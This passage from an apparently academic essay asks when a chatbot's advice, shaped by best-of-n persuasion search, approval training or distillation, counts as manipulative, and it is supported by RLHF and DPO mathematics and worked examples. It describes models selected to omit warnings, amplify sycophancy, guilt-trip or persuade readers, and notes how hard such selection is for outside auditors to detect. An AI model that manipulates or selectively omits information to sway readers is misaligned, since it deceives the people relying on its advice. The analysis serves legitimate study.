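Suppose all sixteen drafts about the brother are true, relevant and fairly argued. The winning draft is still tainted, because the software picked it for its effect, but on Pepp and colleagues' account that isn't enough to make it manipulative.

Klenk's verdict would depend on why the drafts are honest. Klenk says a marketer can put up a poster describing a medicine's real benefits without manipulating anyone, even if the marketer doesn't care about the aims of everyone who passes. Suppose the marketer prints sixteen accurate posters and keeps the one that sells the most medicine. If the marketer would have kept a misleading poster that sold more, the accuracy is just luck and the choice fails Klenk's test. The choice seems to pass if the marketer threw out any misleading posters before comparing sales. The Zurich team's check for harmful content didn't screen out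 misleading drafts this way, since it let the invented identities through.

Even a strict filter may not be enough. Klenk imagines someone who can influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. He thinks we shouldn't conclude from this that the person couldn't manipulate Spock. At first it is hard to see how they could, if every proof is sound and Spock can check it.

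One way that picking the most persuasive draft can manipulate a reader is by favoring drafts that leave something out. Suppose the reader has mentioned that the brother is behind on his rent, and each draft has an even chance of mentioning the risk of eviction. The drafts that omit it are still honest, since short advice can't cover everything. But if omitting it makes readers more likely to refuse the loan, and the judge ranks drafts by how likely they are to bring about a refusal, the judge will pick a draft that omits it whenever there is one. With sixteen drafts, at least one will omit it in all but about 1 case in 65,000. A reader who got a single unselected draft would have had an even chance of hearing about the risk. If the judge ranked the same sixteen drafts by how fully they covered the reader's situation, the reader would almost certainly hear about it.

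## The view that taint depends on how much training changed the message

If the software had ranked the sixteen drafts by how fully they covered the reader's situation, the reader would almost certainly have heard about the risk of eviction. Klenk's proposed test for indifference similarly compares what the system wrote with what it would have written to this person if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference suggests that some other aim explains the reply.

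The difference view also requires comparing how likely the message was with how likely it would have been without selection for effect. For the first reader's copy of the loan advice, the natural baseline is the reference model, which is the model before approval training.

### Two comparisons that can disagree

Suppose the reference model answers questions like the reader's with a guilt trip ("After everything he's done for you...") 30% of the time, because people often write that way. If the rate is still 30% after approval training, a comparison with the reference model shows no change. But Klenk's comparison is with a system that aims to reveal reasons. Such a system would rarely write a guilt trip, so this comparison shows a clear discrepancy.

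Training can also change a model's messages a great deal without tainting them. Suppose raters like thorough answers, and training raises the share of replies that mention eviction from 50% to 90%. A system that aimed to reveal reasons would have mentioned eviction too. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar reason for moving a model away from its starting point. If half of all people believe some misconception, a model should know about it but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers.

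Klenk's comparison can also miss indifference. The politician who argues rationally only to win votes would say much the same if she cared about reasons, so the comparison would show no discrepancy. Klenk offers it only as an initial idea for detecting indifference.

The difference view has to compare the trained model with the reference model, because taint concerns a message's origin. It would count the warning about eviction as tainted, since raters' reactions made that warning more common. On Pepp and colleagues' account, this taint wouldn't make the warning manipulative, because the warning gives the reader something to reason with.

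### Measuring the change

π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the same probability under the reference model. The ratio of the first to the second is the factor by which training changed the reply's probability. Its logarithm is positive if training made the reply more likely, zero if it changed nothing and negative if it made the reply less likely. A model that feedback training left unchanged, as in Søgaard's example, has a log ratio of zero for everything it writes, so the difference view avoids the verdict that made that case awkward for the inheritance view.

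The log ratio also has a direct link to the reward. Developers who use RLHF don't usually maximise reward alone, because the model could drift towards odd text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

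where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z* just makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this definition for *r* and put the result into the first expression, the reference model cancels out and leaves

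$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}$$

The policy can't affect the first term. The sum in the second is a standard measure of how far π is from π\*, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. So the best policy is π\*, and taking logarithms of its definition gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

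Rafailov and colleagues used this equation to get rid of the separate reward model. Since the log ratio encodes a reward, developers can adjust the language model directly until its log ratios fit people's choices between pairs of replies.

Under the equation, a reply becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds a threshold, β log *Z*, which depends on the other replies the reference model might have given to the same prompt. No reward model scored the first reader's paragraph, but if training had reached this optimum, the paragraph's log ratio would show how well it would have scored against the alternatives.

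Actual training only approximates the optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*) start from the same formula and note that the usual algorithms get close to the optimum only when developers run them nearly to completion on a sufficiently flexible model.

### A worked example

Suppose every reply to the question about the brother is either plain or persuasive, meaning that it pushes the reader towards refusing the loan. Approval training raises the share of persuasive replies from 0.20 to 0.59.

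| Type of reply | Probability before training | Probability after training | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 0.20 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 1.08 |
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.51 | −0.67 |

By the equation above, the gap of 1.75 between the log ratios means that persuasive replies earned 1.75β more reward than plain ones.

Suppose a reader gets a plain reply, as 41% of readers would. Training roughly halved the chance of that reply, so the reader got it despite the pressure from approval. On the inheritance view, it is still as tainted as a persuasive reply from the same model. On the message-choice view, neither reply is tainted, since nobody picked either one for its effect. Only the difference view distinguishes the two, and its verdict on persuasive replies would be the same if their 0.59 probability had come from picking the most persuasive of four drafts.

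The ratio depends on both the reward and the starting share. With the same reward gap, a persuasive type of reply that began at 0.01 would rise to about 0.055, a ratio of about 5.5, whereas one that began at 0.90 would rise to 0.98, a ratio of 1.09. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the change in a behaviour's share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by the share of replies without it. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that the reward hardly favoured a type of reply, or that the model already wrote little else.

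### How many persuasive replies does training account for?

Out of every 100 readers, 20 would have got a persuasive reply before training, and 59 get one after it. If training never turned a persuasive reply into a plain one, those 20 are among the 59, and the other 39, about 66% of the 59, got a persuasive reply because of training.

Tian and Pearl (2013) study this kind of calculation for causes in general in *Probabilities of Causation*. The formula for the share, 1 − 1/ratio, is exact only if the cause never prevents the effect. Otherwise it gives a minimum. For example, training might have made all 20 of the originally persuasive replies plain and 59 of the other 80 persuasive, in which case it would account for every persuasive reply. The true share is therefore between 66% and 100%.

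Courts face the same question when someone who was exposed to a chemical falls ill. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that exposure at least double the risk, because it is then more likely than not to have caused the illness. Training made persuasive replies 2.95 times as likely, so they pass that test. But the calculation doesn't identify which of the 59 readers would have got a plain reply without the training.

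To answer that for one reader, we need to know what the reference model would have written on the same occasion. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) propose a way to estimate this. They treat a language model as choosing each *token* (a word or part of a word) by adding a random number to every candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. They work out random numbers that could have produced one model's sentence, then use the same numbers with a different model.

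If the model chose between persuasive and plain in a single step of this kind, training that raised the persuasive type's score could never turn a persuasive reply into a plain one, and the 66% would be exact. But a real reply involves many such steps. The answer also depends on the assumed method of drawing tokens, since two methods can match on the probability of every sentence and still differ on what the other model would have written.

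The experiments also show why it matters how precisely we describe the message. The researchers had a pretrained Llama 3 model continue the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, then reconstructed what the version trained to follow instructions would have written. In one case, the pretrained model described a man as a weightlifter, and the other version would have described him as a squash player. Small differences in early tokens build up, so two models rarely produce the same sentence, even when the difference between the models has little to do with the sentence's topic.

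It is more useful to ask whether the reference model's reply would have shared a feature that might make the message manipulative, such as leaving out the eviction risk or flattering the reader, than to ask whether it would have been identical. The reference model would almost never have written exactly the same paragraph, so requiring an exact match would make nearly every message seem to owe its existence to training. That would bring back the inheritance view's main problem.

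### How many tokens does training change?

An early study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), compared a chat model with a pretrained model token by token. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts. At each token, the researchers gave the pretrained model the answer so far and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. The pretrained model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were largely stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", and changes were greater near the start of an answer.

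At that rate, about five tokens in a paragraph as short as the loan advice would fall outside the pretrained model's top three. But the method makes the effect of training look smaller than it is, because the pretrained model only has to continue an answer that the chat model has already begun. On its own, it might have repeated the question or invented new ones. The method also misses changes in probability that leave a token's rank the same, as when the top token's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

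*Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) compared a Llama 2 model before and after direct preference optimization and found that training changed its answers far less when the questions were unlike its training questions. This is evidence against treating everything a trained model writes as equally tainted.

More recent studies measure the effects of reinforcement learning separately from those of SFT. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the probabilities of the most likely tokens instead of their ranks, using models rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another, while SFT changed them at many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method and also found that reinforcement learning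 shifted a model's choices much less than SFT did. Both studies concern reasoning tasks, where a correct answer earns the reward, so training on approval might spread its changes differently.

### A few words can carry the effect

Changing only a few tokens can greatly change what a message does. In the loan advice, the brother will "learn that you didn't mean it". If the reference model would probably have written "might learn", training has changed one word and turned a possibility into a prediction. Dropping "usually" from a claim can have the same effect.

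The Qwen team tested how much a few tokens matter by having the pretrained model solve problems from a mathematics competition, but using the trained model's choice at some of the positions where the two disagreed most. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from about 8% to more than 25%, roughly the trained model's level. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens per solution with the pretrained model's choices lowered its accuracy to about 8%. The swapped tokens often looked interchangeable to a human reader, but they changed the rest of the solution. *Nudging* (2024) similarly makes a pretrained model behave like a chat model by inserting the chat model's tokens where the two are likely to disagree.

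This is a good reason not to use the proportion of changed tokens as a measure of taint. It is a weaker objection to the log ratio, which sums the log ratios of all the tokens in a reply, so one token that became twelve times more likely shows up clearly. But the same proportional increase in probability adds the same amount to the ratio whether the token is "Thank" or "will". The ratio measures how much training favoured a wording, and someone still has to judge how that wording affects the reader.

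### Which earlier model should we compare with?

The usual reference model in RLHF is the model after SFT, since reinforcement learning starts there. Whether that model is a fair baseline depends on where the SFT examples came from.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. SFT had the largest effect on those positions. One model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 during SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Training on two popular preference datasets then changed the models' positions comparatively little, because the preferred and rejected replies in those datasets differed mostly in style. When the researchers built pairs of replies that took opposite sides, direct preference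 optimization shifted the models' positions much more.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported a similar pattern in Gemini in 2026. Most of the safety-related properties they examined seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They caution that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

Comparing a model like the one trained on WildChat with its SFT version shows that preference training had little to do with its neutral answers about immigration. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback, so people's approval had probably helped shape the replies in WildChat. Selection for effect had therefore already influenced the new model, through imitation, before its preference training.

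Comparing against the pretrained model doesn't solve the problem. A pretrained model often fails to answer questions, so almost any sensible advice about the brother would have a high ratio, mostly because the model has learned to act as an assistant.

A better baseline would be a second model that goes through the same training without the reward for approval. Suppose a developer rewards accuracy and approval together, and trains the second model on accuracy alone, with the same penalty and starting point. By the earlier equation, the accuracy rewards cancel, and the log ratio between the two models depends only on the approval reward and a constant for the prompt. An accurate reply that raters happened to like would no longer look tainted merely because the developer had rewarded accuracy. If the SFT examples were chosen for approval, the second model would need different examples as well.

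Even this baseline still includes human rhetoric from the pretraining data. Advertisers reuse slogans that sell, and campaigners repeat stories that bring in donations, so selection for effect shaped much of the text that models learn from. A correction to RLHF proposed by Shapira and colleagues illustrates the problem. It subtracts just enough reward from replies that agree with a user's false belief to keep them from becoming more common than in the reference model. In the worked example, the correction would subtract 1.75β from the reward for persuasive replies and bring their share back to 0.20. Training would then not have increased that share, but one reader in five would still get a persuasive reply. If those replies were guilt trips, Klenk's comparison would identify a problem that the difference view, with this baseline, would miss.

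### Who can make the comparison?

The person reading the loan advice can't calculate its ratio, and outside researchers usually can't either, because developers of commercial chatbots generally offer only the finished model. Lin and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues used models whose pretrained versions anyone can download. The Gemini experiment required a version of the model that had only been through pretraining, which Google's own researchers had. Even the developer of a commercial chatbot may not have a second model trained without the approval reward.

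Researchers might not need exact probabilities. They could estimate figures like 0.20 and 0.59 by asking both models the same question a few hundred times and counting how often each kind of reply appears. They would still need access to the earlier model, which only its developer can give them.

Klenk's comparison is easier for an outsider to try. The reader could ask someone who knows about debt and housing to list the main considerations for and against the loan, then check which ones the chatbot left out. If the risk of eviction is missing, the reader learns that the advice left out something important, but not whether approval training caused the omission.

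## Whether training a model to imitate the search changes the verdict

In the worked example, approval training raised the share of persuasive replies to the loan question from 20% to 59%. Software could reach the same share without training by sending the most persuasive of four drafts. The probability that all four drafts are plain is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the reader gets a persuasive reply with probability 0.59.

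Suppose the operator who sent the second reader's copy wants to stop paying for sixteen drafts per question, and trains the model to write, on its first try, the sort of reply that used to win. Engineers call this *distillation*. A third reader then asks about a brother and gets the same paragraph as the other two. This time the model wrote only one draft, and no judging program chose it over others. If the distillation worked perfectly, every possible reply is as likely as it was under the search.

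This is a serious problem for the message-choice view, on which the second copy is tainted and the third isn't. It implies that the operator has removed the taint from every future message just by cutting the computing bill, though readers are no better off. The owner of the pavement machine could likewise note which mark sends the most people towards the shop, cut a stencil of it and unplug the machine. If a stencilled streak then frightened Jane, it would be odd to say that she had escaped the manipulation that earlier pedestrians suffered.

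Unlike a stencil, which copies one mark exactly, a distilled model writes new paragraphs, so the objection is only as strong as the model's ability to match the search on new questions.

### What picking the best draft does to the probabilities

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-n sends a given reply *y*. Let *F*(*y*) be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than *y* only if all *n* drafts do, which has probability *F*(*y*)ⁿ. Subtracting the cases in which all *n* drafts score lower than *y* leaves

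$$\pi^{(n)}(y|x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

For the persuasive type in the example, *F* is 1 and *F*⁻ is 0.8, which gives 1 − 0.8⁴ again.

Any particular paragraph is so unlikely that the software would almost never draw it twice. In that case the formula is very close to

$$\pi^{(n)}(y|x)\approx n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

So picking the best of *n* drafts makes a reply at most *n* times as likely as it would be with a single draft. With sixteen drafts, a reply that outscores nearly all others becomes almost sixteen times as likely, while a reply with a median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

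To measure the overall change, we can average the log ratio over the replies that readers actually receive, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the search's output from the reference model's. If *u* is the winner's place in the ranking, from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best, its log ratio is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. The average of log *u* for a winner is −1/*n*, so the divergence is

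$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the *nat*. One nat corresponds to a factor of *e*, or about 2.72.

| Drafts | Divergence in nats | Typical factor by which the search raised the sent reply's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 368 |

The "typical factor" is *e* raised to the divergence. It makes precise the earlier worry that choosing among a thousand drafts should trouble people more than choosing between two.

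Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely replies, picking the best of *n* drafts can't move its distribution by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with *n*. In the loan example, counting only the two types, best-of-4 moves the distribution by 0.36 nats, while the bound is 0.64. The bound is nearly exact for full paragraphs. If no single reply has a probability above one in a million, the formula for sixteen drafts overstates the divergence by less than 0.0005 nats.

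The bound applies to each reply, so it adds up over a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes software that generated at least twelve drafts at each turn of a political conversation and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. The study's persuasive conversations lasted seven turns on average. Over seven turns, the bound for best-of-12 is about 11 nats.

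### How search compares with what RLHF aims at

At its optimum, RLHF multiplies each reply's original probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and then rescales. Best-of-n multiplies it by roughly *n F*ⁿ⁻¹. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) treats both as one family, in which the multiplier never falls as a reply's reward rises.

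The main difference is that best-of-n uses only the judge's ranking of the drafts. If the judge doubled all its scores, the same draft would win, but RLHF with the same β would push the model further toward high-scoring replies. Under RLHF, an extremely high score can also multiply a reply's probability by far more than *n*, which is the most best-of-n can multiply it by.

This difference disappears if RLHF uses a suitable reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that best-of-n is the solution to an RLHF problem whose reward is log *F*(*y*), apart from a small correction for duplicate drafts. The penalty strength β is 1/(*n* − 1), since *e*^((*n*−1) log *F*) equals *F*ⁿ⁻¹. Searching over sixteen drafts therefore has the same effect as RLHF with this reward and β = 1/15.

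*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) notes that, with an ordinary reward, best-of-n generally differs from the optimum of the usual RLHF objective. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two come close under idealised conditions.

In the two-type example, RLHF and best-of-4 can agree on one question and disagree on others. With a reward gap of 1.75β, RLHF matches best-of-4 when persuasive replies start at 20%. If they start at 1%, the same gap raises them to 5.5%, while best-of-4 raises them to only 3.9%. If they start at 90%, RLHF raises them to 98% and best-of-4 to 99.99%. A developer who wants the model to match the search on every question has to train it specifically to imitate the search.

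### Training a model to write the winner first

The simplest way to train a model to imitate the search is rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the drafts the search picks. This works in theory, but when Gui and colleagues tried it with the best of eight drafts, the model improved only marginally. Their own method trains on both the best and the worst of the eight, so the model also learns from drafts the search would discard.

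Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeat a small search instead of generating many drafts at once. If a model already writes like the better of two drafts from the original model, picking the better of two of its drafts is equivalent to picking the best of four from the original. In the loan example, one round raises the persuasive share from 20% to 36%, and a second raises it to 59%. Four rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 16, which raises the share to 97%.

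The practical version of their method works as follows.

1. The developer starts with two copies of the model after SFT. One copy is the learner. The other, called the anchor, supplies drafts for comparison.
2. For each practice prompt, the anchor writes two replies and the learner writes one. A reward model scores all three.
3. An update makes the learner more likely to write the better of the anchor's two replies.
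4. The learner's own reply incurs a fixed penalty if it scored below both of the anchor's replies, and no penalty otherwise. A further term discourages the learner from moving too far from the anchor in one go.
5. The anchor's settings then move a small part of the way towards the learner's (2% in the main comparison), which makes the next comparison slightly harder.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary RLHF at four penalty strengths on Google's Gemma 7B. Their method earned more reward for a given distance from the original model than any of the four RLHF runs. Google used the method to train several downloadable models, including Gemma 1.1. The reward model in this work predicted general human preferences, not persuasion, but a developer could use the same procedure with a judge of persuasiveness.

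The moving anchor can mislead anyone applying the difference view. Each round of best-of-2 looks like a small step because it can at most double a reply's probability relative to the latest anchor, but four rounds can multiply that probability by sixteen relative to the original model.

### How good are the copies?

So far, distilled language models have come close to real search but have not matched it. The winner of a best-of-8 search beats a fresh draft about 89% of the time, according to the judge that picked the winner. One of Gui and colleagues' distilled models beat the original model about 85% of the time. Amini and colleagues tested another method on film reviews and summaries of Reddit posts. Their model came closer to real best-of-n than the other trained models they compared, but real search still scored higher.

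Recent studies of control tasks, where a program chooses actions instead of words, are less encouraging for distillation. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) reports that on one robot task a distilled policy eventually matched best-of-n's 96% success rate, but learned more slowly. On a second task, where best-of-n reached 91%, the researchers found no setting that made distillation work. On a set of puzzles, the distilled policy peaked at about 30% and then got worse, while best-of-n reached 40%. *FASTER* (2026) also found that distillation did substantially worse than its own method of selecting actions. It attributes this to the scores changing during training, which meant that the behavior the distilled policy was trained to imitate kept changing too.

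There are still good reasons to expect trained models to imitate the search better. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as doing the search's computation during training instead of repeating it for every input, which is attractive to a company with millions of users. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a mathematical limit on how far a single reply from a trained model can fall short of best-of-n. The limit depends partly on the training loss.

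It would be a poor defence of the message-choice view to point to the imperfect results and say that search and training are different processes with different outputs. If a distilled model reproduces 90% of the search's effect on what people read, it would be strange if the moral objection to the search did not apply to the model at all. The defence would also get weaker each time engineers improved the imitation, although nothing about the ethics of persuasion would have changed.

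### What still differs when the outputs match

Even a perfect copy of the search may leave an auditor less to examine. The search wrote fifteen other drafts for the second reader. If the operator kept them, an auditor could check whether they mentioned the risk of eviction, and whether the judge regularly preferred drafts that left it out. The third reader's paragraph comes with no rejected drafts. An auditor who had the reference model could generate some drafts for comparison, but an outsider usually couldn't.

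This makes search easier to investigate, so regulators or journalists have good reason to care about the difference. But being harder to investigate doesn't make the third paragraph any less manipulative.

A developer who trains a model to leave warnings out treats readers hardly any better than an operator who deletes them. Perhaps the discarded drafts make a difference, because if one of them warned about eviction, the software deleted an existing warning, whereas nobody wrote one for the third reader. But both readers had the same chance of hearing about eviction.

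A more important difference is that search scores each draft for the particular reader. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model predicted how much a draft would change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. A personalised version also used the person's starting opinion, their written explanation of it and nine demographic and political details. A distilled model can respond to the same facts if they are in its prompt, but no program predicts the reader's reaction when it writes. Replacing the judge that morning might have changed which draft the second reader got, but it would not have changed the third reader's reply.

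On a causal-history account, this difference can reasonably matter, because it is a fact about why the message was sent. It seems to affect how personal the manipulation is more than whether there is any. A con artist who studies you for a week is conning you in a more intimate way than one who tells you a story that has worked on similar people, but both are conning you. Pepp and colleagues' condition covers both cases, since it allows the influence to have worked on other people relevantly like the target. Klenk's criterion also gives the same answer for both, because persuasiveness explains the choice of means whether that choice was made when the message was written or during training.

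Search is also easier to switch off or redirect than behavior trained into a model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) observes that when people's preferences change, a developer using best-of-n only has to update the reward model, whereas a developer who has trained the preferences into the language model has to retrain it. An operator who searches for persuasive replies can therefore stop at any time, so continuing is in effect a choice. Someone who downloads a distilled model has no search to turn off and may not know what its developer rewarded.

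The person who downloaded the model may be innocent even if its messages are manipulative, but that doesn't change why the model writes as it does.

A trained model also applies what it learned to questions for which nobody scored any replies. Amini and colleagues trained their summarising model only on posts from two Reddit relationship forums, and it mostly did about as well on posts from other forums. This is useful for summaries, but a model distilled from persuasive advice about money might become equally pushy when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine, even if the judge would have scored a cautious answer higher. A search would have scored the medicine replies themselves. The distilled model's replies would then differ from the ones a search would pick, and readers may be worse off with them.

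The reward may also have come from a different audience than the one the model addresses. Suppose the judge learned what persuades people from debates on r/ChangeMyView, and a developer trained a model to imitate its choices, and that model now advises people frightened of losing their homes. What persuaded the debaters may have no particular tendency to persuade these readers. The model's messages might then fail Pepp and colleagues' condition, even though the developer meant them to persuade. A search can have the same fault, since its judge also learned from earlier people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 earlier conversations. But the judge in a search can take the present conversation into account, and a developer can replace the judge when the audience changes.

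On causal-history accounts, the audience should matter, because it affects whether a message is there partly due to how such messages influence people like the reader. The number of drafts that existed when the software sent the message should matter much less. If the third reader resembles the people whose reactions shaped the judge, distillation hasn't removed what made the search manipulative on these accounts.

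### Can the message-choice view be repaired?

A defender could widen the view so that a message is tainted if someone chose it for its effect or trained a model to reproduce such choices. This gives a sensible verdict on the third copy, but it is hard to stop the wider view from covering the first copy as well.

In the two-type example, the approval-trained model writes persuasive replies exactly as often as it would if a developer had run a best-of-4 search for replies that raters like and then distilled the results. In both cases, the reason is that raters preferred the persuasive replies. It is hard to see why the first reader's paragraph should count as manipulative if the developer used search and distillation but not if the developer used ordinary RLHF.

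The defender can still distinguish the first copy from the third by what the reward measured. The operator distilled a search for persuasive replies, so the third reader's paragraph is there because such replies were expected to change minds. The company rewarded approval, which raters can give without changing their minds. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns the signal and would apply equally to two searches or two training runs. The difference view also needs it, because a ratio of 2.95 measures only how strongly the selection favoured persuasive replies, not whether the judge was looking for persuasion or the raters just happened to like it.

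## Whether selection in training explains what a single message says

Pepp and colleagues count an influence as manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to affect people as it does. So even if we know that a developer selected for persuasion, that selection must also help explain the particular message. Training could explain why a model writes persuasively in general, but it is less clear whether it explains why one paragraph tells one reader that the brother will "learn that you didn't mean it".

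Philosophers of biology have disputed a similar question since the 1980s, which is whether natural selection explains why a particular giraffe has a long neck or only why long-necked giraffes are the ones that exist. Nobody seems to have applied this dispute to a chatbot's messages, and messages differ enough from animals that any application is tentative.

### The classroom with an entrance test

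In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a third-grade level. The entrance rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, one of the children in the room, can. Sober thinks natural selection similarly explains which organisms exist, while inheritance and development explain the traits of each one. Philosophers call this the *negative view*.

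Explaining why something exists isn't the same as explaining why it has one trait rather than another. In Sober's example, a sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings him dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. This distinction answers the objection that animals, unlike schoolchildren at a door, owe their existence to selection. On that objection, selection for thumbs seems to explain why you have them, because you wouldn't be here if your ancestors' thumbs hadn't helped them survive. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, rejects Sober's conclusion but agrees that the objection fails. If it worked, we could also explain your thumbs by saying that your ancestors benefited from having an appendix.

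Sober then argues that selection makes no difference to an individual's traits. Suppose selection favours trait G over trait B, and a parent with G has offspring with G. If selection had favoured B instead, that parent would have had either no offspring or the same offspring with G, so none of its actual offspring would have had B.

Picking the most persuasive of sixteen drafts closely resembles the entrance test. The software had finished every draft before the judging program compared them, so the prompt, the model and some random draws explain the winning draft's content. The tournament explains why the second reader saw that draft instead of another.

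*Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?* (Nanay 2005) argues that Sober overlooks competition. When food is scarce, an animal survives to pass on its traits partly because its rivals died, so their deaths help explain its offspring's traits. Drafts also compete, since the software sends only one. But the winning draft has no offspring, so the elimination of its rivals explains only why the software sent it. Nanay accepts that selection can't explain adaptations when the winners spread without changing, as when the fastest-growing crystal takes over a pool.

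### Neander's lottery

Karen Neander accepted Sober's conclusion for single-step selection. But she argued that natural selection is often *cumulative*, meaning that earlier selection changes which variants are likely to arise later.

Neander's example is a lottery with seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) works out the mathematics. Matching the winning ticket takes about 22 billion guesses on average if you redraw every number each time, but fewer than 80 if you keep each number once it is right and redraw only the others. Keeping the right numbers removes bad tickets and also changes which tickets are likely to come next. Similarly, a complex organ needs many mutations, which would hardly ever have come together if selection hadn't made the earlier ones common. Neander concluded that selection does help explain why you have a thumb.

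The effects of selection can accumulate during training. In Sessa and colleagues' method, each round builds on the improved model from the round before, so twenty perfect rounds of picking the better of two drafts would be equivalent to picking the best of about a million drafts from the original model. If the judge preferred one kind of reply to everything else, that reply could become the trained model's usual answer, even if the original model wrote it only once in a million times. Picking the best of sixteen drafts from the original model would produce it only about 16 times in a million.

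By Neander's reasoning, training explains a message's content more deeply than search does, because ratings affected the probability of each word before the model wrote it, while the judging program evaluated the words only afterwards. The message-choice view ranks them the other way, with training as background and the choice of a draft as what matters.

But the reversal depends on when the search happens. Software could pick the best of sixteen opening sentences, have the model continue from the winner, and then pick again. Selection would then be cumulative, because each choice would affect what the model wrote next. Hackenburg and colleagues' software did something similar across a conversation. The draft it sent at one turn became part of the text the model responded to at the next, so from the second turn onwards, earlier selection helped determine which drafts the software could choose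 from.

### How cumulative is real training?

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles Neander's lottery. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make models produce a film line about life being like a box of chocolates. When only the complete line earned a reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. The researchers also gave partial credit for near misses, and found that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never showed before.

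Training on approval usually gives partial credit. A reward model can score a slightly warmer reply slightly higher, so a warm manner can develop through many small steps.

Training makes good drafts turn up more often, which a filter cannot do. This is true even if, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues, reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model mainly changes how often the model gives replies that were already within its reach. Every ticket in Neander's lottery was also possible from the start, and cumulative selection made an extremely unlikely one likely.

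*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's drafts. When the model wrote sixteen solutions to a competition mathematics problem, they had 15.6 different openings on average before training and 3.2 after. Anyone picking from the trained model's drafts would therefore have much less variety to choose from.

As in the Qwen team's experiment, a few tokens accounted for most of the improvement from training. The two models disagreed about the best token at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's choice at those positions recovered 90.5% of the improvement. If approval training works similarly, people's ratings may explain a few decisive words in the loan advice, and pretraining may explain most of the rest.

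*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes an ongoing disagreement among researchers about whether reinforcement learning can give a model knowledge that it lacked. The answer matters a great deal for mathematics but less for manipulation, because pretraining data already contains plenty of flattery and guilt trips, and reinforcement learning only has to make them more common in the model's messages.

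### Could the same message have said something else?

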